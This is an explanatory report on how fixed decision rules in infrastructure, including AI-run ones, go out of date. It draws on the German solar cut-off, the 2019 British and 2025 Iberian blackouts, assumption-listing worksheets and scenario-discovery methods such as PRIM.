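# Adaptive and Fixed Decision Rules for AI Systems That Run Critical Infrastructure

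## Fixed rules, adaptive rules and AI in infrastructure

In 2005 and 2006, Germany introduced a rule requiring small generating plants, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Solar power was then a negligible part of German supply. By 2011, about 9 gigawatts of it could have switched off at once, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), while the reserve of the whole European grid could cover a sudden loss of up to 3 gigawatts.

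The rule made sense when it was written. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency climbs when generation exceeds consumption, so shedding a little generation brings it back down. Between 2005 and 2011 the rule stayed the same and the devices worked as designed, but the number of devices grew greatly. The frequency in Germany has actually reached 50.2 hertz, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again in the European disturbance of 2006, according to Döring of Ecofys, a consulting firm that studied the problem for the grid operators.

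AI has made it more urgent to decide what should happen to a rule that people have delegated to a machine when the conditions behind it change. AI systems now forecast electricity demand, review planned outages and, in some waterworks, set valves and chemical doses with little human involvement. They act on thresholds and parameters fitted to particular conditions, as the solar plants did.

### Terms

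A *decision rule* specifies what a system does in response to what it observes, for example "release water when storage exceeds X". A *threshold* is a value in a decision rule at which the action changes, such as 50.2 hertz. A *fixed rule* keeps its thresholds and parameters until people outside the system replace them. An *adaptive rule* includes a procedure for changing its own thresholds or parameters, or for requesting that change. It often helps to think of an adaptive rule as two rules, an *inner rule* that runs the equipment and an *outer rule* that decides when to revise the inner one.

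The German plants had an inner rule but no outer rule. As late as October 2011, the *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* by FNN, the forum that writes Germany's grid connection rules, said it had previously been unclear whether old systems needed retrofitting.

An *adaptation tipping point* is the condition at which the current rule stops meeting its objectives. For the solar cut-off, this was roughly when the capacity that would switch off together passed 3 gigawatts. A *signpost* is a quantity that people monitor to see whether a rule is nearing its tipping point. Installed solar capacity on the low-voltage network would have been a suitable signpost for the cut-off. The *trigger value* is the signpost value at which a revision must begin. It has to be reached before the tipping point because revisions take time. The *lead time* is the time from the decision to revise a rule until the revised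 rule is working.

In Germany the lead time was long. Revised settings for new plants were voluntary from April 2011 and compulsory from January 2012, and an ordinance of July 2012 required existing plants to be retrofitted by the end of 2014. Döring puts the number of systems to retrofit at about 400,000 and the feasible rate at 8,500 to 11,000 a month. At that rate the work would take three to four years, but the ordinance allowed less than two and a half. In August 2014 pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported delays, which Germany's Renewable Energies Agency attributed to the number of parties involved: network operators, system owners, installers and inverter manufacturers.

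Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar by mid-2012, some 70% of it on the low-voltage network. Assuming linear growth from 2005, the affected capacity grew by roughly 3 gigawatts a year, enough to use up the whole margin before the tipping point in about one year. This estimate is crude, because growth started slowly and an earlier retrofit would have covered fewer roofs, but a trigger value set at the tipping point itself would clearly have prompted action much too late. By the time Döring wrote, the worst case had reached about 14 gigawatts.

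Monitoring can produce a *false alarm*, in which a trigger fires although the relevant conditions have not changed, and a *detection delay*, which is the time between a real change and the trigger firing. Neither would have mattered much for a count of solar panels. With a noisy signpost, such as the error of a demand forecast, a more sensitive trigger usually shortens the delay but also causes more false alarms.

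Finally, *deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Wind forecast errors are an ordinary uncertainty, because an engineer with a long record of them can calculate how much reserve will cover 99% of them. By contrast, engineers in 2005 would probably not have agreed on the odds of having 31 gigawatts of solar by 2012, or even on how to calculate those odds.

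### Responding to change and changing the rule

A thermostat set to 19 °C follows the same rule all day as it switches the heating on and off. Turning the dial down to 17 °C changes the rule. The difference is easy to see in a thermostat, but AI systems respond to so many inputs, in such varied ways, that they can look adaptive even when their rules are fixed.

K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, for example, uses AI to set the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes software that reads the temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity of the incoming water and sorts it into one of ten types. The software then predicts and sets the dose using a model suited to that type, such as one for heavy rainfall or one for excessive algae. The AI responds to sudden changes in real time, whereas human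 operators, who relied on laboratory tests and reference tables, took more than half an hour.

All of this behaviour is a response to inputs, and in a storm the system follows a different branch of the same rule. The models draw on one to three years of operating data. If the river began to carry a kind of water absent from those data, an ordinary classifier would still assign it to one of the ten types. *Re-optimisation*, which means computing new parameters for a rule from newer data, would change the rule but keep the form its designers gave it, so refitting the ten dosing models would not add an eleventh type.

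A rule produced by machine learning can therefore still be a fixed rule. Once engineers stop training a model and install it, its parameters do not change until somebody replaces them.

The degree of human involvement is also separate from whether a rule is fixed or adaptive. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure: full automation, supervision with the power to override, compulsory human approval of each high-impact action, and human command over goals and limits. These modes describe who acts and who sets the limits, so a regulator cannot tell from them whether or how the rule can change. For example, a solar inverter that cuts out at 50.2 hertz follows a fixed rule with no human involvement, while an advisory tool might need a person's approval for every action and still retrain itself every night.

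### Four kinds of rule

A *fixed* rule is the easiest to test and certify, because the system runs the same rule that the inspector examined. Its weakness is that, like Germany's 50.2 hertz setting, it can go on working exactly as specified long after it has stopped being safe, and nothing in the rule reveals the problem. Germany had a similar problem with low frequencies. A later study for the ministry found that plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid would need them most.

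Other rules are *reviewed on a schedule*. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, calculates once a year how much it needs in ancillary services, such as reserves, that keep the grid stable. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), an annual figure helps the companies that supply customers hedge their financial risk, but it could at times underestimate what the grid needs to stay reliable. If conditions change just after a review, the next review is most of a year away.

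A rule *revised when a trigger fires* is reopened when a specified condition is met rather than on a set date. A German version might have required the grid operators to reconsider the 50.2 hertz setting once low-voltage solar passed, say, 1 gigawatt. That would have cost very little, but somebody in 2005 would have had to identify solar capacity as the thing to watch. That is the hard part, and a trigger tied to the wrong indicator gives no protection.

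In a *continuously learning* rule, the parameters change with each batch of new data, without a separate decision to revise them. The rule can follow gradual change closely, but it can also learn from a broken sensor as readily as from a real shift, and the version in service is no longer the one that passed last month's tests. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Salah Khuhro, an executive at the grid software vendor OATI, reports the view of a 2026 panel of grid practitioners. He writes that governance, reproducibility and validation matter too much in a control room for anyone "to update a model blindly in real time". Operators' feedback shapes later versions instead.

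A rule is adaptive if scheduled review, triggered revision or continuous learning is part of the rule itself. If review depends on somebody remembering to hold it, the rule is still fixed. Designers can combine these procedures, for example by letting a trigger bring forward an annual review. With any of them, designers can add two protections that are separate from the rule. *Safety limits* are bounds on operation that neither the AI nor an automatic revision may change. A *fallback* is the simpler automatic or manual operation that takes over when operators withdraw the AI.

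### Where AI sits in a control system

*Operational technology* is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from sensors and valves at the bottom to office networks at the top. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners in five other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which describes uses of AI at each level of the model.

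| Level | Typical equipment | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supply data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
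| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data, production management systems | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary office and company IT | Workflow, threat detection, analysis of exported plant data |

The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it cannot be used to count actual uses. It does show that predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, away from the equipment.

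The level affects how an error reaches the physical world. A bad output at level 1 can move a device directly, while a bad recommendation at level 3 takes effect only if an operator accepts it, which is a weak barrier if operators accept everything. The level also affects lead time. The German cut-off was set in the inverters, at the bottom of the hierarchy. Most of the retrofits needed only new software or a changed setting, but qualified installers had to make the change hundreds of thousands of times. Replacing one model on a central server would have been far quicker.

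Utilities are now putting AI into that same bottom layer. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how the meter manufacturer Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that meters can run AI models themselves. Remote updates could make revision much faster than it was in Germany, but they would also let one faulty revision reach many devices at once.

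### What AI does in power and water

In electric power, AI is well established in forecasting and advice but rarely has direct control. A 2025 ERCOT document describes machine-learning tools that forecast the charge held in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, with hourly updates and forecasts up to a week ahead. It lists real-time optimisation only as a potential use. In October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done.

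Financial incentives, however, favour using AI. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports the two power companies' own figures: $20 million saved by optimising dispatch (which plants run and how hard), and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts. These figures cover only cost and don't show how the models would perform under unfamiliar conditions.

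In California, AI review of outage requests moved quickly from pilot to routine use. In September 2025 Stewart and colleagues described an AI assistant for this task as a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. By Khuhro's account in 2026, a set of AI agents was in production there, analysing more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro's company built the system, so the account's praise should be treated with caution, but it is clear enough that the agents check and flag requests while human reviewers make the decisions.

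Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana as a successful example of AI directly controlling the grid, but say that safety concerns otherwise make people cautious about fully autonomous optimisation. The utility's AI reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. That figure may include outages prevented by maintenance planning, because the same passage also describes a system that predicts which transformers are about to fail so that crews can replace them, and it gives no separate count for each function.

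The US government is also funding tools that are not yet in service. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. One of its projects, under Brookhaven Lab, has $14 million to take foundation models (large general-purpose models that users adapt to particular tasks) from proof of concept to use on the grid.

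Water treatment has gone further. According to K-water, models at its Hwaseong plant compute new settings every one to five minutes and control valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. Accounts from outside visitors support this description. Leaders of the American Water Works Association toured the plant in November 2025, and AWWA (2025) describes AI running the plant's major processes, from inlet valves to filtration. Notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government record minimal human involvement in setting chemical injection rates.

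It is harder to say how far this holds beyond Hwaseong. Shin counts 43 plants with the technology in 2025. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026), a release from a K-water supplier, counts 44, but adds that operators have struggled to follow the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations, which has limited trust and adoption. If operators can decline the AI's recommendations, it is an adviser at least part of the time. MakinaRocks sells a remedy for this problem and so has a reason to stress it, but having the software installed still does not mean that a plant runs itself. Elsewhere in South Korea the work is at an earlier stage. A state research institute demonstrated autonomous treatment control in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, and Busan launched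 a project for its own AI plant in April 2026, according to Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026).

None of these accounts involves much continuous learning. ERCOT expects its staff to keep creating and tuning models as its grid evolves. For now, the typical AI in infrastructure is a trained model that doesn't change between releases, so the practical danger is that, as in the old German case, a rule becomes outdated while still in use.

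### Where the planning methods come from

Planners worked on the problem of rules that go out of date long before AI. Around the end of the Cold War, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which needed plans that would hold up even if the assumptions behind them failed. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, set out robust decision making, which tests a plan against many simulated futures. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, working on Dutch water management, introduced dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which lay out alternative actions in sequence and use adaptation tipping points to mark when each would stop working. These methods are meant for plans that people revise over years or decades. A dosing model that computes a new setting every one to five minutes will apply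 a mistaken assumption 288 to 1,440 times a day.

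## Listing the assumptions behind a threshold

A threshold usually reaches its users without the reasons for choosing it, which stay in old committee papers or in the memory of an engineer who has since retired. Anyone checking whether the number still makes sense has to reconstruct what its designers assumed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) give a procedure for doing this that they developed while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead.

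### The procedure

Planners begin by stating the plan. They use a written one if they can, because everyday practice tends to mix old plans with improvised fixes. For a threshold, the statement should give the value, the action and the purpose. Stating the purpose makes the threshold easier to criticise. If the rule is "Disconnect at 50.2 hertz to bring a slightly high frequency back down", planners can ask when disconnecting would have a different effect.

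Planners then list the plan's assumptions, meaning the claims about the future on which it rests. Dewar and colleagues count such a claim as an assumption whether or not it is true, because people will defend a shaky judgement as a plain fact. Some assumptions are written in the documents. To find the unwritten ones, planners ask of each choice in the plan what the world must be like for that choice to be right. They can learn about an army's assumptions from its decision to stress offensive operations, because another army might sensibly prefer defence, but they learn almost nothing from a promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would choose the opposite.

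Implicit assumptions can matter most. The team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them implicit. They published nine of the 23 as examples and judged only the implicit ones among those nine to be arguably important.

An assumption is "important" here only if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. The Army expected to fight alongside allies, but it would operate in much the same way without them, so that assumption did not qualify. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective did qualify, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if they were not. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls such important assumptions "load-bearing".

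Finally, planners mark the vulnerable assumptions, which are those that some plausible event could make false within the planning horizon. Without a horizon, every assumption would count as vulnerable. For a threshold, a sensible horizon is the time until the next guaranteed review plus the lead time, because the old value will stay in force at least that long.

People find it hard to imagine events that break with current trends, so the Army team asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant. The team matched the questions to the list of assumptions and chose four pairs for closer study. Insiders are essential for listing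 assumptions, but Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may be better at imagining how those assumptions could fail.

Each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable then needs a signpost. It may also need a *shaping action* to help keep the assumption true, or a *hedging action* to prepare for its failure.

Planners can never know that the list of assumptions is complete, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove the method works. Their evidence is that planners found it useful. If the list grows too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking assumptions by importance multiplied by probability of failure, but they warn against cutting assumptions early. A planner in the 1980s might well have deleted "the Soviet threat in Europe disappears" as too unlikely.

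### A worksheet for one threshold

The procedure fits on one sheet of paper if the "plan" is a single threshold. The worksheet below is for a hypothetical AI that schedules a grid's spare capacity, which is the power stations and batteries kept ready in case supply falls short. The threshold is the minimum spare capacity the AI will accept for a given hour.

| Kind | Assumption | Consequence if false | What could make it false |
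|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | Severe cold and still air rarely cover the whole region together | Wind output is lowest when demand peaks | A weather pattern missing from the records |
| Equipment | Reserve plants start when called | Some of the spare capacity exists only on paper | Ageing plants, frozen fuel lines |
| Demand | Large customers change their consumption gradually | One swing uses up the reserve | Data centres that disconnect together |
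| Sensors | Readings mean what they meant when engineers built the model | The AI schedules for the wrong demand | New meters, rooftop solar that hides consumption |
| Other parties' settings | Small generators stay connected during a disturbance | The loss exceeds the one the reserve was sized for | Thousands of devices with the same cut-off |
| Legal limits | The operator may draw on neighbouring grids | Less help arrives than planned | A new market rule or export limit |
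| Training data | Next year will resemble the years in the data | Forecast errors grow | Any of the changes above |

The team uses the third column to test whether an assumption is load-bearing, and the fourth to test whether it is vulnerable. If the team seriously tries to fill in both cells and can't, it can give that row the lowest priority. Each remaining row needs someone who can find out whether the assumption still holds. For "other parties' settings", that person probably works for another company.

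That row is also the easiest to leave too short, because other people respond to rules. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) describes a water company that required central approval for replacements above a certain cost. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below the limit. Repairs became easier and the system more reliable, but costs rose and the threshold no longer worked as intended. Forecasters for the Channel Tunnel made a similar mistake on a larger scale. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports that most studies ignored competition from low-cost airlines and the prices that ferry operators would charge in response. Twenty years after opening, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted.

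Hermans and colleagues recommend listing the critical assumptions of everyone whose cooperation the plan needs. They accept that the list can't include events nobody expected, but it lets people see when events depart from what they expected.

### What a trained model assumes

Dewar's team could interview the people who wrote the Army's doctrine. Interviews work poorly for machine learning because a training procedure, not a person, often sets the model's internal thresholds from data. The developers may have no reason for a particular value except that the model predicted well.

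The biggest unstated assumption is that new conditions will fall within the range of the training data. Checking each input separately is not enough to test this. Suppose a model uses five inputs and engineers divide each into ten bands. There are 100,000 possible combinations, but a year of hourly records has only 8,760 entries, so it can cover at most 9% of them. Many of the missing combinations are physically impossible, but some are just rare, such as a very cold, windless evening with two power stations under repair. Every reading on such an evening could be within its normal range even if the training data had no example of that combination.

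A model can also make errors within the range of conditions covered by its data, because the relationship between those conditions and the outcome can change. For example, if households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, electricity demand at 0 °C will be higher than it used to be.

Past operators' decisions affect the data too. If they always called in an extra plant before a cold evening, the records will show few shortages on cold evenings, and a model could treat those evenings as safe. The training objective also contains a judgement about how bad different errors are. A model that minimises average error treats 500 megawatts too much reserve as no worse than 500 too little, even though too little can cause a blackout.

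To recover these assumptions, a reviewer can ask the developer for four things:

- the dates, places and operating conditions that the data cover;
- the records that engineers removed as errors, since these may include the outages and extremes that matter most;
- the quantities that affect the outcome but are not among the inputs;
- the penalty that training placed on each kind of mistake.

The reviewer can also test the model on values just outside the range of its training data. A model built from ordinary decision trees, for example, gives the same forecast at −15 °C as at −5 °C if its training data included nothing colder than −5 °C and the other inputs stay the same. If the supplier will not provide the training record, the reviewer should enter "unknown" on the worksheet and treat the assumption as one that would change the threshold if it were false.

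### Germany's solar cut-off

The next three cases, which involve conventional rules rather than AI, show that competent engineers can leave a published setting in force for years after its assumptions have weakened. A trained model with frozen parameters can fail in the same way, and its assumptions are harder to identify. The cases cannot show how often AI systems fail this way or whether a learning system would have adjusted sooner.

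The German cut-off at 50.2 hertz rested on the assumption that the combined output of the plants switching off at that frequency would stay small compared with the European reserve. This assumption belongs in the worksheet under "other parties' settings". An inspector who tested any single inverter would have found nothing wrong, because the assumption was about the inverters' total output.

The obsolete setting created a danger, but studies revealed it before a disturbance did, and no blackout followed. As part of the correction, old plants went through a long retrofit, and new plants now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises.

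### Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019

If a fault separates a local network from the main grid, a small generator that keeps running can endanger repair crews and equipment. British generators therefore carried protection to detect the separation. One common type measured how fast the frequency was changing and switched the generator off if the rate exceeded 0.125 hertz per second. The setting was based on the assumption that the main grid's frequency would never change that fast, so a faster change must mean that the generator was cut off.

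Basic physics shows what this assumption required. Heavy spinning turbines store energy, which slows any change in frequency. Just after a sudden loss of generation, the frequency falls at about

rate = 50 × P / (2 × E)

where P is the lost power in megawatts, E is the stored energy in megawatt-seconds and 50 is the normal frequency in hertz. Setting the rate to 0.125 gives E = 200 × P. After a loss of 1,000 megawatts, the setting would therefore work as intended only if the grid held more than 200,000 megawatt-seconds of spinning energy. Wind farms, solar panels and undersea cables supply little of it, and they were replacing coal plants that supplied a lot.

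The grid's managers knew this. In 2014 the regulator, Ofgem, approved a looser setting for local plants of 5 megawatts or more, but many smaller generators kept the old one. Meanwhile, National Grid paid to limit the largest single loss of generation or to keep extra turbines spinning, which covered the loss of one large source but not two. In Dewar's terms, these payments were a shaping action because they kept an ageing assumption true.

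On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The grid operator's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) lists the generation that was lost. The Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost 244, and another type of separation detector disconnected about 150 megawatts of small generators. The frequency then fell fast enough to trip detectors with the 0.125 setting, which disconnected roughly 350 megawatts more. The losses totaled 1,481 megawatts, while the reserve was about 1,000.

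Even so, the frequency stopped falling at 49.1 hertz and began to recover. About a minute later a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, and the grid lost another 210 megawatts. The frequency fell again, and at 48.8 hertz automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

Both large plants failed for reasons unrelated to the old setting, but the setting may have determined whether customers lost power. Without the 350-megawatt loss, the total lost by then would have been 1,341 megawatts, less than the 1,481 that the grid had already withstood at 49.1 hertz. The comparison is rough, since the first drop had used up some of the reserve, but it suggests that the newer setting could have prevented the power cuts.

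The power cut also exposed a setting on commuter trains. Dozens shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and many needed a technician to restart them. A programme to change the remaining generators' protection settings, mostly to 1 hertz per second with a half-second delay, ran from 2019 to 2022.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal involved several rules, all about voltage. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that equipment absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, while equipment producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control it locally.

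In Spain this was mainly the job of conventional power stations, under a procedure from 2000. A 2014 decree required renewable plants to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. CNMC's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2025* (2025), a decision by the Spanish energy regulator, gives the limits of that ratio. At the absorbing limit, a plant takes in about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power it produces. If plants at this limit cut their output by 500 megawatts, they also absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, and the voltage rises even if it is already too high.

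The arrangement could work if enough conventional plants were running in the right places, if they responded properly, and if voltage changed slowly enough for people to react. By April 2025 all three assumptions were weak. On the day of the blackout, wind and solar made up about 70% of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional stations were providing voltage support, and few were in that region. Bialek adds that a fire had disabled one plant and that its replacement did not connect in time.

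In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, both of which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and so absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts. Within about 20 seconds, another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and then 928 across several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further and set off the next one. By 12:33:24, the whole system had collapsed.

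Other settings left very little room for error. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on lines where most of Europe stops at 420, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Operators switched shunt reactors, the large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, about 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic emergency plans, designed mainly for a shortage of generation, activated and disconnected customers. This raised the voltage further, although Bialek notes that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

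Obsolete rules helped to cause this blackout, but the panel found other factors too. Its simulations indicate that larger margins of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some failures were unrelated to the age of the rules. Many plants had protection settings that did not comply with the rules in force, and several conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, puts most of the blame on those generators and says that it had scheduled enough capacity. It has an interest in that conclusion, since the regulator opened proceedings against both it and the power companies in April 2026. The panel partly supports Red Eléctrica's account, but also faults the rules for not specifying how quickly generators should respond and for attaching no financial penalty to poor performance. A worksheet for the Spanish rules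 would therefore have needed a row for the assumption that plants do what the rules require.

Bialek reports that Portugal faced similar conditions to Spain but had renewable plants above 1 megawatt help to control voltage, and that it had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse pulled it down. The two grids differ in other ways, including their voltage limits, so this isn't a clean test, but it does make it hard to blame renewable energy as such. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more spinning energy would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. A lack of spinning energy was another popular explanation for the blackout, and it was the assumption that had failed in Britain. A planner who listed only this best-known danger would have missed the voltage problem.

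Spain's regulator, CNMC, explains that its reactive power charges for large consumers dated from a time when the grid needed to limit absorption. The charges penalised only excess absorption, but by the 2020s the grid often needed consumers to absorb more, especially when demand was low. From 2024, a pilot project paid some consumers for absorption that the ordinary charges discouraged.

The correction was under way long before the blackout. Red Eléctrica says that it asked for a new voltage procedure in 2020. After pilot projects and consultations, the formal proposal reached the regulator in March 2024. The regulator approved it on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Renewable plants then had to volunteer for the new service and pass tests, which added to the lead time. According to pv magazine, 365 installations of all types had applied by mid-February 2026, and 74 had qualified.

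The regulator, CNMC, approved urgent temporary measures in October 2025, extended them four times and adopted an adjusted version in January 2026. Its *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026) improved the payments for plants that follow real-time instructions and left a broader revision for later. That revision may move more technical values into annexes, which Red Eléctrica can update without reopening the whole procedure. Red Eléctrica had already used this power in spring 2026 to relax the tolerances that were discouraging plants from joining.

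## Finding the conditions under which a rule fails

A reviewer can use a worksheet of assumptions to identify what could go wrong with a rule, but not how severe the problem must be before the rule fails. Forecasts can get a little worse, or a reserve plant can occasionally fail to start, without anyone losing power. The reviewer needs numbers, and usually a simulation, to find the limit.

The hypothetical grid AI from the worksheet therefore needs numbers too, all of them invented. It holds a fixed 900 megawatts of reserve every hour. If the grid needs more power than the AI predicted, the reserve makes up the difference. If the gap exceeds 900 megawatts, the grid is short and the operator must find emergency power or cut customers off. The operator tolerates up to 50 hours of shortage a year.

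### Testing one rule against many futures

In robust decision making, analysts start with a rule and look for the futures in which it performs badly. This differs from a conventional analysis, in which they start with a forecast and choose the rule that performs best if the forecast is right.

Analysts first write the rule into a simulation and keep it unchanged. For the grid, the rule is "hold 900 megawatts", and the simulated operators can't raise the figure when supplies get tight, because the aim is to test the rule as written. Analysts also decide what counts as a failure, which here is more than 50 hours of shortage in a year. Finally, they list the quantities that nobody can predict, such as the size of forecast errors or the growth of data centres, and give each a plausible range.

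Analysts then draw many combinations of values from those ranges. Each combination is one possible future, and a computer runs the rule in all of them, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The analysts choose the futures for variety and do not need to assign them probabilities. They mark each run as a success or failure and look for a few conditions that most of the failures share. The people responsible for the rule study those conditions, change the rule or add to the list of uncertainties, and run the test again.

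Under deep uncertainty, good probability estimates don't exist, so leaving probabilities out of the analysis doesn't waste information as it otherwise would. Engineers might argue for months about the odds of a data centre boom but quickly agree that the rule fails if demand swings by more than a certain amount. They can then discuss whether such swings are likely enough to justify paying for protection.

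Models can match the same historical record and still project very different futures. In an early use of the method, Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies in a model that had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept 1,611 futures that reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, yet emissions in these futures differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of the 21st century. A forecasting model that fits its training data well has the same problem, because other models would fit those data equally well and give different answers once conditions change.

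### Describing the failures

Operators can't do much with a list of several hundred failed runs. *Scenario discovery* is the search for a short description of them. The description is usually a "box", meaning a range for each of a few uncertain quantities, such as "forecast errors above this size and fewer than 95% of reserve plants starting". Analysts judge a box by two measures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

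density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

If coverage is low, the rule often fails under conditions the box leaves out. If density is low, the box includes many futures in which the rule works. Machine learning practitioners call these measures recall and precision.

The usual search method is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every future and cuts thin slices off one side at a time until the box is small. At each step, it removes the slice that leaves the highest concentration of failures in the remaining box. As the box shrinks, density generally rises and coverage falls, and the analyst chooses where to stop.

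EMA Workbench's tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies PRIM to data that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010. The data come from 882 runs of a model of energy from plant matter. Bryant and Lempert marked 89 of the runs as cases of interest, which correspond to the failures discussed in this section.

| Box | Conditions | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
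|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Smallest box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Larger box | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Larger box, weakest condition removed | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The smallest box contains only failures, but it misses almost half of all failures and takes six conditions to describe. The larger box contains 22 more failures but also 20 successes. One of its four conditions was not statistically significant, and removing it added one failure and seven successes to the box. The three remaining conditions are easy to explain: plant matter is scarce, the last-resort supply of it is expensive, and demand falls little when prices rise.

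In the tutorial, a search for a second box to describe the other 21 failures found none that was good enough. That leaves nearly a quarter of the failures without a simple description, and a planner who watched only those three conditions would miss them.

Decision trees are the main alternative to PRIM. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees often achieve better coverage and density but need too many boxes to be practical. In the tutorial, the tree split the futures into eight boxes, five of which contained failures. The best of the five had 61% coverage and 64% density, so PRIM's single box was simpler and more accurate for these data.

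### The Colorado River Basin Study

One of the most extensive uses of robust decision making concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the seven states that share the river and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps them manage it, began studying whether the existing management would still work up to 2060. People rather than AI operate the dams, but they follow decision rules. The study's simulation covered 12 reservoirs, each with its own operating rules, in monthly steps.

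The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios of water demand and two of reservoir operation to make 23,508 futures. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Study Report* (2012) describes the four sources of the flow sequences. Three were the record of observed flows since 1906, a reconstruction of flows back to the year 762, and a blend of the two. Their average flows were between 14.7 and 15.0 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The fourth source, a set of climate models, gave an average of 13.7 million.

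The study counted a future as a failure for the lower part of the basin if Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery found two conditions that together made the lower basin vulnerable:

- the long-term average flow is below 15 million acre-feet a year;
- at some point there is an eight-year drought in which the flow averages less than 13 million.

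Neither condition is unusual. The first is a flow below the average of the observed record. The second had already occurred in the nine years from 2000, when the river fell about 28 million acre-feet short and its flow averaged roughly 12 million acre-feet a year. The record already contained this vulnerability, which is why the study named it "Low Historical Supply" and why the existing rules had almost no margin.

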